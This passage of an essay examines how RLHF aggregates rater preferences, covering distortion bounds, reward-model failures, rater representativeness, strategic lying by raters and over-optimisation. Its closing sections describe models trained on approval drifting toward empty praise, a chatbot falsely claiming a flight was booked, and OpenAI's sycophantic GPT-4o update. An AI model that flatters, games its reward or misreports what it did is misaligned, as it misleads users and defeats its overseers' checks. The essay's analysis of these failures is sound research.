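Even under this assumption, the information is incomplete. At s = 4.6, when a rater likes two answers almost equally, an extra hundredth of utility for the better one raises her chance of choosing it by 1.15 percentage points. The average over the whole scale is 0.49 points per hundredth. Weak preferences therefore have up to 2.34 times as much influence, relative to their size, as strong ones.

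For example, suppose there are many possible answers, and about 19% of raters get a utility of 1 from one special answer and nothing from the rest. The other 81% get nothing from the special answer and 0.1 from each of the others. The minority's strong preferences then cancel out the majority's weak ones, and every comparison comes out 50–50. A developer who sees only the pooled choices can't tell which answer is special and has to guess. The special answer would give an average utility of 0.19, while almost any guess gives 0.08.

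Gölz and colleagues call this kind of loss distortion. They define it as the highest average utility that a developer could have achieved if he had known everyone's utilities, divided by the average utility that his method does achieve, in the worst case for that method. A distortion of 1 is perfect. They prove that if each rater makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

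(s/2) · (1 + e^−s) / (1 − e^−s)

which is 2.34 at s = 4.6, and roughly s/2 when s is large. The example above comes close to this limit, with a ratio of 2.3.

Without the penalty for drifting, the standard method's worst case is at most the square of this bound (about 5.5 at s = 4.6) and, when s is large, at least about s. The same mathematics applies to Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to users' votes. Gölz and colleagues warn that a lower-ranked model there could be several times more useful to the average user than the top one.

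With the penalty, the worst case for the standard method grows exponentially with s. Suppose raters compare two short answers, X and Y, almost always with Z, a long answer by a professional writer. For 96% of raters, Z has a utility of 1, X 0.2 and Y 0. For the other 4%, Y has a utility of 1, and X and Z have 0. At s = 4.6, Y beats Z 4.9% of the time and X beats Z 4.4% of the time, so Y gets a higher reward than X. This does harm if the starting model almost never writes answers like Z and the penalty keeps it from changing much. Training then can't move the model to Z, which has a much higher reward than either, and instead shifts it from X toward Y. Average utility ends up near 0.04, whereas X would have given 0.19. In the rare direct comparisons between X and Y, raters would choose X 69% of the time.

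The example relies on raters comparing answers that the model would rarely give. It is still unknown how badly the standard method can do when the compared answers come from the starting model. This matters because developers often collect comparisons in roughly that way.

All these bounds are theorems, and Gölz and colleagues don't test them on a trained model. The bounds describe the worst-case population, which may look nothing like real users. They also put everyone's utility on the same scale from 0 to 1, so a cleaner who would lose her job can count for no more than a householder with an equally firm taste in prose style. A distortion of 2.34, or even 1, would do little to reassure a developer who rejects that comparison.

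### Overruling everybody

If all raters prefer one answer to another, the Borda rule ranks the preferred answer higher. A real reward model may not, because its scores can't be set separately. The model computes them all from the answers' features, so a change that improves one score also alters others.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, prove that this can reverse a unanimous preference. They study linear reward models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. Their proof uses six answers in three nearly identical pairs. In this numerical version, the features are how strongly an answer supports the levy and how friendly it sounds:

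| Answer | Support | Friendliness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| A′ | 1.9 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| B′ | 0.9 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| C′ | −0.1 | 0.05 |

Sixty raters like support for the levy, and like friendliness three times as much. The other 40 dislike support and don't care about friendliness. All 100 prefer C′ to C, the 60 because it is friendlier and the 40 because it supports the levy less. But the Bradley–Terry fit gives support a weight of about 0.22 and friendliness about 0.09, so C′ scores 0.018 points lower than C.

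The mistake barely increases the reward model's loss. C and C′ are so similar that their scores are almost equal whichever one ranks higher, so the loss on that pair is about 0.70 instead of 0.69. To rank them correctly, the model would have to give friendliness more than twice the weight of support. That would worsen its predictions for the other pairs, whose members differ much more from each other.

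The theorem covers a wide class of loss functions, so switching to another common one wouldn't solve this. Ge and colleagues propose a different rule, based on Copeland's, that fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers the answers that the linear model can place there without contradicting a unanimous preference, and chooses the one with the most head-to-head wins. The resulting ranking respects every unanimous preference, and it matches the majority's ranking whenever that ranking is consistent and the model can express it.

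They stress that their results are theoretical and that they weren't trying to outperform existing methods. Real reward models usually learn their features as well as the weights, which makes them more flexible than the ones in the proof. Halpern and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy have extended the failure to richer models. According to Dong and colleagues, Hollender and Kraiczy also offer a milder fix, in which the right weighting of the comparisons in the Bradley–Terry loss can restore unanimity.

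*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a training algorithm for linear reward models and tests it on synthetic and real preferences. The algorithm's rankings violate unanimity and majority preference less often than those of a linear Bradley–Terry model. This suggests that the problem also occurs outside specially constructed examples, though it doesn't show that users of a finished chatbot would notice a difference.

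### Near-duplicates

Language models often express the same answer in many ways, and the number of versions in the data can change which answer wins. In the example with 60 and 40 raters, suppose the developer adds three paraphrases of B, the answer without a recommendation. Raters don't care which version they get, so each version wins half of its comparisons with the others. Each still wins 40% of the time against A and always wins against C. B's Borda score falls from 0.7 to 0.58, because most of its comparisons are now with its own paraphrases, and it wins only half of those. A still wins 60% of the time against every other answer, so it gets the highest reward.

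The raters' opinions haven't changed. The developer has only sampled more answers of one kind. This can easily happen when a model writes the candidate answers, because its answers tend to cluster around a few ideas. The developer can delete exact copies, but deciding when two differently worded answers are the same is harder.

Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, which gives less weight to answers that closely resemble others in the data. The method treats every possible answer as a point on a map, with similar answers close together. Each answer in the data gets a weight equal to the share of the map that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. The four versions of B would then share roughly the weight that B had alone. If raters' preferences change smoothly across the map, the method guarantees that adding a near-duplicate hardly changes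 any reward. But someone has to decide which answers are close together on the map. If they place a polite refusal next to a rude one, the method will treat the two as versions of the same answer, regardless of what raters think of rudeness.

### Asking each rater twice

The developer can recover some of the lost information with little extra effort by asking each rater the same question twice. Suppose raters split 50–50 between two answers. They may all be indifferent, or half may strongly prefer one answer and half the other. The first round of answers looks the same in both cases, but in the second round, indifferent raters repeat their choice about half the time and raters with strong preferences nearly always do.

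The same idea works with two different questions. In the earlier example with one special answer, suppose each rater compares that answer with two others. If only her utilities link her two choices, she has a 31% chance of picking the special answer both times. Any other answer has a 25% chance of being picked both times when neither of its rivals is the special one. With enough raters, a developer could use this difference to find the special answer, even though each answer has a 50% chance of winning any single comparison.

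Halpern and colleagues report a more general result for linear models. Under mild structural conditions, two comparisons from each rater are enough to work out how common each set of tastes is in the population. A developer can then use any measure of welfare, such as one that prefers an answer giving everyone two points to an answer giving half the people three points and the other half one, though the averages are equal. One comparison per rater doesn't provide enough information to make that choice.

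More comparisons from each rater help only if the developer keeps track of who made them. Gölz and colleagues show that, however many comparisons each rater makes, their lower bound on distortion still applies to any method that rarely or never chooses an answer that loses to every rival. The Borda rule is one such method. OpenAI had more than enough comparisons from each of InstructGPT's contractors, but the standard training loss ignores who made them.

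Premise 4 is therefore more plausible for total welfare than the single-comparison results suggest, provided the model of how people choose is right. That condition is demanding, because a careless rater's random choices would count as indifference.

### Lotteries and Nash learning

If the target is what the majority wants and majority preferences form a cycle, no single answer is best, but the developer can still give each answer a probability and draw one at random. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities that no other answer or lottery beats on average. That is, if one answer is drawn from the maximal lottery and one from a rival, the share of raters who prefer the first minus the share who prefer the second has an expected value of at least zero.

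With three equal groups of 30, the maximal lottery gives each answer a probability of one-third. If the groups instead make up 40%, 35% and 25% of the raters, in the order of the first table, A beats B by 30 percentage points, B beats C by 50, and C beats A by 20. The lottery then chooses A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. Against B, for example, drawing A adds 0.5 × 30 = 15 points to the lottery's average margin and drawing C subtracts 0.3 × 50 = 15 points, so the two are even.

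Such a lottery exists for every set of comparisons. When there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery chooses it, so it picks A in the example with 60 and 40 raters. Adding exact copies of an answer doesn't change the result, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can, however similar they are. The drawback is that two residents may ask the same question about the levy and get opposite advice. Some people will regard this as fair to a divided population, but a resident who asks only once won't know that the population is divided.

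Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2024, applies the idea to a whole language model. The developer first trains a preference model, which takes two answers and predicts how often raters would choose one over the other. Since it doesn't score each answer separately, it can represent cycles. The language model then plays a game against versions of itself, and the player whose answers the preference model favours wins. Training aims for a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing its answers. It also penalises both players for drifting from the starting model.

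Gölz and colleagues prove that when each rater makes one comparison, no method can guarantee lower distortion than Nash learning. At s = 4.6, Nash learning guarantees a distortion of at most 2.34 for any choice of pairs and any penalty strength, as long as the benchmark is the best model that drifts no further from the starting point. At the equilibrium, the trained model at least ties with every model the penalty allows, including the one with the highest average welfare. Weak preferences can have up to 2.34 times more influence for their size than strong ones, so two models can tie even when their average welfare differs, but only within that limit.

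If raters' choices are perfectly consistent, this guarantee disappears. Nash learning would then pick A even when the 60 gain one point each and the 40 lose five each. When one answer beats every rival by majority vote, Nash learning picks it. It protects average welfare only to the extent that people choose less consistently when little is at stake for them.

Munos and colleagues tried the method on a language model that summarises text, and compared its summaries head to head with those of other models. Halpern and colleagues list several later training methods that also use self-play. The technique does run on real language models, but winning such comparisons doesn't confirm the welfare guarantee, because nobody measured how much the summaries were worth to each reader.

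Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured distortion using people's ratings of four coffees. They turned some of the ratings into one simulated comparison per person, trained on those, and used the rest to calculate welfare directly. In the group that fared worst, the best single lottery was on average 1.28 times as good as the one Nash learning found, well below the theoretical worst case. A method that can serve different groups different coffees reduced the figure to 1.08. The test involved no language model, and choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among the answers a chatbot could give about the levy.

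## Whom the raters stand for and what they stand to gain

Premise 5 is that the raters stand for the population, and that they stay honest when the result matters to them.

People can stand for others in two ways. A poll of 1,000 residents stands for a town because the respondents resemble the other residents. Their answers are evidence of what everyone thinks, but they have no right to decide anything. A councillor stands for the town because its voters chose her and can remove her, even if she is older and richer than most of them and her opinions may be poor evidence of theirs. A contractor who rates chatbot answers usually doesn't stand for the chatbot's users in either way. A company picked her, and the users don't know she exists.

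Some people hope to combine the two. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* describes the view that a large, diverse assembly can represent the public if its organisers recruit the members at random. Random selection makes the members typical but doesn't give them authority, so residents who never agreed to use such an assembly could complain that strangers had outvoted them.

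### From 40 contractors to 1,500 participants

InstructGPT's pool of about 40 contractors would have been too small to be a good sample of its users even if OpenAI had chosen them at random. A view that 2% of users hold would be missing from a random pool of 40 about 45% of the time. If a million people use the model, 20,000 of them hold that view.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited a much wider pool of 1,500 people, born in 75 countries. Participants talked to chatbots about topics of their own choice, including some that were controversial where they lived. They rated replies from up to four of 21 language models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with no guidelines on what a good reply was. For Britain and the United States, the researchers also recruited samples that roughly matched the census by age, ethnicity and gender.

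The ranking of the models depended on who was rating. One model was four places lower among American participants than in the overall ranking, and another was seven places higher among Africans. Kirk and colleagues then let small groups from the American sample choose one model for everybody, and calculated how well it would suit the rest. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a worse model. Groups of 100 men tended to choose worse for the whole population than groups of 100 from the full sample. Groups of 100 white people chose slightly better for the population on average than the mixed groups but worse for people who weren't white, so a developer who checked only the average would have preferred the all-white groups.

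Even a perfect panel would have left many people dissatisfied. If the most popular model were shown alongside three others chosen at random, it would be an American participant's first choice only 45% of the time.

All of PRISM's participants were English-speaking adults who worked on Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies, and the sample leaned towards white, Western and educated people. *PLURAL* (2026), which presents a competing dataset with about 18,000 rows each for India and Brazil, criticises PRISM for its Western slant and lack of diversity in values.

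### What changes with the raters

The PRISM experiment chose among finished models, whereas Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, trained models on different people's ratings. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to each rate five answers to prompts about gender, using five-point scales for qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. An uncensored model had written the answers, and some were vile.

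Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. These percentages come from a regression on ordered ratings, so they probably describe odds rather than distances along the scale. The researchers then trained seven fairly small language models on ratings from one group at a time. On a 0-to-100 scale, training on women's ratings gave toxicity scores 3.5 points lower than training on men's. Training on liberals' ratings gave emotional awareness scores about five points higher than training on conservatives'.

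OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini assigned these scores and agreed with human experts 85% of the time. But the groups disagree about what counts as toxic. Men might be as satisfied with the model trained on men's ratings as women are with the one trained on women's. The experiment shows that the choice of raters affects how a model behaves, but it can't show whose ratings are better.

Balancing the groups wouldn't capture all the disagreement either. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. For toxicity, it was 0.38 among women and 0.38 among men. A panel with the right share of women could therefore still leave out what many women think.

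What the researchers did with disagreement mattered more than which group they asked. They trained on the toxicity ratings in five ways:

| Ratings used in training | Fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 24.2 |
| The average for each answer | 22.9 |
| The majority's rating | 15.8 |
| One rater's rating | 14.6 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | 3.9 |

Suppose three people rate an answer's toxicity 1, 1 and 5. Taking the majority's rating of 1 treats the answer as harmless, while keeping all three ratings preserves the one strong objection. Part of the difference may come from the amount of data, since the last method discards about six answers in seven. But averaging also leaves one rating per answer, and it worked almost as well as keeping every rating. That makes it more likely that the minority's ratings contained useful information.

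A varied panel also needs varied answers to choose from. Ali and colleagues cite research that found far less variety in the answers of 21 leading language models than in the preferences of 15,000 people in five countries. If all the candidate answers reflect one outlook, raters with other outlooks can only pick the answer they dislike least.

In Chua, Lee and colleagues' *Hidden Consensus* (2026), 20 Malaysian raters could accept as many answers to a prompt as they liked. For example, a rater might accept both 1957 and 1963 as the year the country became independent, because Malaya became independent in 1957 and Malaysia was formed in 1963. Three raters judged three answers to each of 107 prompts. For 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were each accepted by two or more raters. Training towards a single winner would keep only one of those answers.

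That figure is less striking than it looks, because the raters accepted 65% of all the answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of the prompts would have passed the same test. The study shows that people are often content with several answers. Its evidence that each answer reflected a distinct outlook is much weaker and rests mainly on the reasons that raters wrote down.

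### How many raters one answer needs

A developer with 1,500 raters could still show each answer to only one of them, as OpenAI did with most of InstructGPT's comparisons. Tests of AI models usually use three to five raters per answer. If the public is split 60 to 40 on whether an answer is toxic, most of a random group of three will side with the minority 35% of the time. Three raters also can't distinguish a 60–40 split from a 75–25 one, since they can only split three to nothing or two to one.

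In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) worked out how to divide a fixed number of ratings between more items and more raters per item. The researchers, at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology, built a simulator and fitted it to five real datasets, including ratings of toxic comments and unsafe chatbot conversations. The simulator generated verdicts from a crowd of raters and from two models, one that matched the crowd's pattern of disagreement and one that deviated from it. The researchers then checked how reliably a test could tell which model matched the crowd better.

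For each dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one measure of quality. These smallest totals almost always required more than ten raters per item, and therefore fewer than 100 items. Testing whether a model matches the whole spread of opinion takes more raters on fewer items than testing whether it matches the most common verdict, which benefits from many items with a few raters each.

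Related studies point to even larger numbers. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that collecting as many as 100 ratings per item could give more repeatable results than spreading the same budget over more items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for the same person rating many items, which on one measure raised the best number of raters for a chatbot-safety dataset from 40 to 100. A harsh rater is harsh on every item she sees, so another rating from her adds less information than one from someone new.

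All three studies are about testing models, and their numbers may not apply to training, where a reward model can learn from similar answers that other people rated. But a developer who wants to know whether a model reflects the public's disagreements needs a test that can detect them.

### When an AI model does the rating

Hiring a hundred people to rate each answer is expensive, and a developer can have an AI model do it instead. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, developers write a list of principles. A model then uses a principle to choose between two answers, and its choices help train the reward model. In the original version, people still judged which answers were more helpful, while the AI model judged which were less harmful.

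Suppose one principle is to respect voters' freedom to make up their own minds. The judging model has to decide whether a chatbot that recommends the bus levy violates this principle or merely answers the resident's question. The people who wrote the principle influence the result, but so do the developers who trained the model and the people whose writing and ratings taught it what "respect" means.

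Ali and colleagues object that fixing principles in advance bypasses human disagreement and risks imposing a narrow set of values. A defender of fixed principles can reply that anyone can read and criticise them once they are published, unlike the tastes of 40 contractors. This is an advantage for people who think alignment requires a fair procedure. But a small group still writes the principles unless the developer lets others take part.

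The public might agree on a list without agreeing on much else. Participants in PRISM wrote their own instructions for an AI model, and factual accuracy was one of the main themes. They also rated the importance of different qualities from 0 to 100. Qualities such as accuracy and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, but reflecting the participant's own values averaged only 54, and those ratings varied widely. A list headed by accuracy would be popular, but it wouldn't settle whether the chatbot should recommend the levy.

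Using several AI judges adds less variety than their number suggests. Kohli, in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine leading models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Together they provided about as much information as two independent judges, because they tended to make the same mistakes. In a standard formula, n judges whose errors have a correlation of ρ are worth

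n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Nine are worth two if ρ is about 0.44, and at that correlation a thousand would be worth only 2.3. On questions of value, which have no agreed answer key, a shared slant would be harder to detect.

### Which public?

A developer who wants to consult the public has to decide who belongs to it. In *Who is the public?*, Dai (2026) reports on a workshop she ran at Berkeley on public feedback about AI and describes three possible answers.

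The public might be the people who use a system. Dai has studied posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, which show what users bring up without being asked by researchers. But she calls ChatGPT users "a very particular choice" of public. In the town, a system's users might include commuters from elsewhere who never pay the levy, and exclude a cleaner who doesn't own a computer.

A second possibility is to recruit people for studies or polls. Researchers can then include non-users and ask about whatever they like, but the setting is less natural and the sample may be unrepresentative in other ways. Dai notes that academic studies typically pay up to $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 American states, and that nobody at the workshop was sure how this affects who takes part. Still, polls can reveal large differences in opinion that a developer would miss by asking only users.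 One speaker showed that AI experts and users of the chatbot Claude generally viewed AI positively, while a representative sample of Americans generally viewed it negatively.

The third option is to accept reports from anyone who wants to make one. This can uncover problems that no researcher thought to ask about. However, the people who report are likely to be those with the strongest complaints, so their number is weak evidence of how common a problem is.

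None of the three publics includes everyone whom a system affects. PRISM excluded children, as most paid studies do. People who aren't born yet can't belong to any panel, although a child born in the town in ten years may depend on whether the town keeps its buses. No sample can match future people's opinions, because they don't have any yet. Neither future people nor animals can authorise anyone to speak for them.

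A developer could appoint someone to argue for future people, as Wales has done since 2016 with its commissioner for future generations. But living people choose the commissioner, and future residents can't correct her in time. Asking raters to imagine their grandchildren's interests has the same weakness. Both may be better than ignoring future people, but the developer still collects the values of people alive now, including their concern for others.

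### When lying pays

A wider panel creates a problem for the other half of premise 5, because the people who most deserve a say often have the most to gain by exaggerating. A contractor on another continent doesn't care whether the town keeps its buses, so a modest fee may keep her honest. Residents are far better representatives, but they would have to pay the levy or lose the service.

In the earlier example, where 60 levy supporters rank A over B over C and the other 40 raters rank B over C over A, B wins under the Borda rule by 0.7 to 0.6. Suppose 21 of the 60 pretend that B is their last choice. B then wins only 79% of its comparisons with C instead of all of them, so its score falls to 0.595 and A wins with 0.6. The 40 can't counter this, because they already put B first and A last.

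A rater needs 20 allies to do this, and they have to know roughly how everyone else will answer. In a pool of 40 contractors with the same split, nine would be enough. If all 60 join in, A still wins, but C overtakes B, even though every rater actually prefers B to C. The reward model would then score C above B, and the chatbot would be trained on those scores. Since training with a drift penalty leaves some probability on lower-ranked answers, even the raters who lied might sometimes get an answer they like less than B.

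### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that changing the voting rule won't solve this in general. Their theorem covers rules that take a ranking from each voter and choose a single winner without using chance. It has three conditions:

- The rule accepts every combination of strict rankings.
- At least three options can win.
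- The rule is strategyproof, so no voter can ever get a winner she prefers by misreporting her ranking, whatever the others report.

The only rules that meet all three are dictatorships, in which one particular voter's favourite among the options that can win always does.

With two options, a majority vote is strategyproof, because voting for the option you like less can only help it. Adding a third option can give voters a reason to lie. In the example, the 21 liars change the result between A and B by misreporting what they think of B and C.

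A developer could avoid this problem by drawing one rater at random and using her favourite answer. Raters would have no reason to lie, since a rater's report counts only if she is drawn, and she then gets what she asks for. But this rule ignores compromises. If every rater has a different favourite but they all have the same second choice, the second choice never wins.

The theorem also allows strategyproof rules when people's preferences are suitably structured. Suppose five residents want levies of $0, $40, $120, $150 and $300, and each prefers amounts closer to her own. If the town adopts the middle figure, $120, the resident who wants $300 gains nothing by claiming to want $1,000. She could change the middle figure only by naming an amount below it, which would lower it. If the town used the average instead, the same lie would raise the levy from $122 to $262.

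### The price of strategyproof training

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Thomas Kleine Buening and colleagues, applies this to training a model. Each of k raters compares n pairs of answers and cares how the final model behaves. She can judge by her own tastes or consistently pretend to have different ones. The developer wants to maximise the raters' average welfare.

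They show that two training methods designed for people with diverse preferences aren't strategyproof. With one of them, a single rater can cause almost unlimited damage. In their example, she disagrees strongly with everyone else and pretends to care a great deal about a feature of the answers that matters to nobody, including her. The resulting model can have an average welfare close to zero when a nearly ideal one was available.

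Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategyproof method achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare, where k is the number of raters. With 40 raters, that is 2.5%. Suppose each rater has a favourite answer worth 1 to her and nothing to the others, and one further answer is worth 0.99 to everyone. A method that always follows one rater picks her favourite, so the average welfare is 1/40 instead of 0.99. More data wouldn't help, because the loss comes from the need to prevent lies, not from uncertainty about what people want.

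This bound describes the least favourable population, and most disagreements are milder. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore propose a method that performs better under extra assumptions. It uses each rater's comparisons to estimate how much weight she gives each feature, such as friendliness or support for the levy. It then takes the middle weight for each feature, much as the town took the middle levy. To allow for errors in the estimates, it chooses the model that does best under the least favourable weights that fit the data.

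The method is only approximately strategyproof. If the comparisons cover enough kinds of behaviour, the most a rater can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, so quadrupling the comparisons halves it. One part of the bound on lost welfare grows with the number of raters, so doubling the number of raters may require each of them to make four times as many comparisons to offset that growth.

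The developer must also be able to adjust each feature independently, for example by making a chatbot friendlier without changing how strongly it supports the levy. But real features often change together. A more thorough answer, for instance, is usually longer. The middle weight can also be far from the average. If 60 raters slightly like a feature, with a weight of 0.1, and 40 hate it, with a weight of −1, the middle weight is 0.1 but the average is −0.34. The method would then promote a feature that lowers average welfare. Its guarantee of approaching the best model can therefore hold only for populations where middle and average tastes are close. Kleine Buening and colleagues also assume that the raters represent the population, so the method addresses only one half of premise 5.

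### Charging for influence

A developer can also get around Gibbard and Satterthwaite's result by charging people for their influence. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) adapts a scheme that economists call VCG, after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves. Groups with different preferences report how much they value a model's possible answers and how many members they have. The developer trains the model to maximise the total reported value, and charges each group for the value the others lose because it takes part.

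Suppose 60 people would each pay $1 to have the chatbot give answer A, and 40 would each pay $5 to have it give B. B wins by $200 to $60. Without the group of 40, A would have won, so that group pays the $60 that A was worth to the others, or $1.50 per person. If the 60 claimed that A was worth $4 to each of them, A would win by $240 to $200, but they would owe $200 for an answer worth $60 to them. Understating B's value doesn't help the 40 either, because their payment depends only on the other group's report.

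With these payments, each group does best by reporting its preferences and size truthfully, whatever the others do, and no group is worse off for taking part. The payments always go from the groups to the developer. That might suit companies sharing the cost of a model, but contractors expect the developer to pay them.

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to individual raters. Each rater reports how good each answer is as a share of 100%, and wants the combined result to be as close as possible to her own view. If the developer takes a plain average, she has a reason to exaggerate. Suppose she thinks answer A deserves 70% and the only other rater gives it 30%. If she reports 70%, the average is 50%, but if she reports 100%, the average is 65%, which is much closer to her view. Park and colleagues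 attach a penalty to raters' reports, designed so that each rater does best by telling the truth.

Both schemes assume that people weigh the model's behaviour against money in a simple way, so a well-off householder can buy more influence than a cleaner who cares more. VCG is also vulnerable to collusion. If the developer charges people individually, two supporters of A can each claim that it is worth $1,000 to them. A would then win even if one of them dropped out, so neither changes the result alone and they both pay nothing.

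### What people have observed

The results on strategyproof training and payments are theorems, but the examples that motivate them are mostly hypothetical, such as contractors who distort their ratings to spread a political narrative. Park and colleagues mention people who give extreme scores on rating websites to pull the average their way. This behaviour is familiar, but it doesn't involve training a language model.

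Evidence from related settings suggests the concern is reasonable. Paying people to spot what their own party would like made them less accurate in the headline experiment, and some UMA voters bet on the disputes they were settling. In 2016, users of Microsoft's chatbot Tay worked together to make it post racist messages, and the company took it offline within a day. Those users understood that what they typed affected what Tay said to others, although they weren't raters.

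Hired contractors have less opportunity to lie because they rarely know which comparisons will matter or how their colleagues answered. Golden questions may also catch those who lie carelessly. Systems that anyone can join, such as Community Notes, make it easier for raters to coordinate. A developer who replaces contractors with volunteers from the affected public, as advocates of representation recommend, therefore has more reason to worry about lying.

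Ali and colleagues told all their participants that the ratings would help train future models, so some may have rated strategically. Because everyone received the same message, the results can't show whether it affected the ratings. A developer could find out by telling a random half of the raters that their ratings will shape a public chatbot and the other half that nobody will use them for training, and then comparing the two groups' answers on contested questions.

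## What happens when a system is trained on approval

Premise 6 is that a system trained on raters' approval serves what its designers meant that approval to measure. But even honest, representative raters sometimes approve of an answer for reasons other than its quality, and a model trained to win their approval will give more such answers.

Suppose a resident shows a chatbot her letter to the council about the bus levy and asks what it thinks. Before training, the chatbot gives useful criticism 69% of the time, a careless reply 30% of the time and empty praise 1% of the time. Raters' scores are 2 for useful criticism, 0 for careless replies and 3 for empty praise. A developer who checked the scores at this point would find that they track quality well, since useful answers score 2 and the rest average only 0.1. The last stage of training then multiplies each answer's probability by e^(r/β),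 apart from rescaling, where r is the score and β the strength of the drift penalty:

| | Useful criticism | Careless reply | Empty praise | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 69% | 30% | 1% | 1.41 |
| β = 1 | 91% | 5% | 4% | 1.93 |
| β = 0.2 | 32% | 0% | 68% | 2.68 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.3% | 0% | 99.7% | 3.00 |

Mild training improves the chatbot, because it mainly removes careless replies. Stronger training replaces the criticism with praise. The average score rises throughout, so a developer who watches only the score will think the chatbot is still improving. Halpern and colleagues note that without any penalty, the best-scoring answer gets all the probability.

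A measure tends to become less reliable once people aim at it, which economists call Goodhart's law and AI researchers call over-optimisation. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on its outputs. When they optimised a language model's answers for a small model's score, the score from the large model rose at first and later fell, while the score from the small model kept rising.

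More comparisons can correct a reward model that is wrong about what raters like, but they can't help if raters like the wrong answer. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) lists several reasons why they might. Raters may enjoy hearing that they are right, or rate advice before it has had any consequences. They may also be unable to see what the chatbot did, as when it says it has booked a flight but the booking failed.

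### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, because the new version flattered users too much, a fault researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI published a short account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May. According to the longer account, the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

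OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

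Changes that are harmless individually can add up in this way. For example, suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 2 points and a flattering one 1 point, while the thumbs signal gives them 1 and 3. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight and the primary signal has the rest, the honest answer scores higher, by 1.8 to 1.4. After one change raises the thumbs signal's weight to 30%, the honest answer still scores higher, by 1.7 to 1.6. After a second raises it to 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 1.8 to 1.6.

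Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't specifically identify sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-launch test for it. The company launched the update because of the users' positive response, and later wrote that this was "the wrong call".

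The A/B test was a poor check on this update. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, among other things, and the update had added this feedback to training. A model trained to get more thumbs-up should do well on that part of the test even if its advice hasn't improved.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

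The company then promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and give more weight to what hands-on testers report. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain models before release.

It is still unclear how much of the flattery came from the thumbs signal. In its short account, OpenAI blames too much focus on short-term feedback. In the longer one, it says that each of several changes "may have played a part", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers. Neither account describes an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal. The evidence about the launch decision is clearer, since OpenAI says that users' approval outweighed its testers' doubts.

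### How people rate flattering advice

A 2024 paper by the AI company Anthropic, quoted in Fortune (2026), found that AI assistants are generally sycophantic, probably in part because people's judgments favour sycophantic answers. But *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out that the evidence linking training to sycophancy is mostly observational and often doesn't show whether the cause is the reward model, the training algorithm or both.

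Experiments can at least test whether people prefer flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments on advice about personal conflicts. The version in *Science* (Cheng and colleagues, 2026) added a third, for a total of 2,405 American participants.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts. The researchers chose these from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, using only cases where other users had said yes. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. One experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants thought it came from a person or an AI system. In the remaining experiment, participants recalled a real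 conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds.

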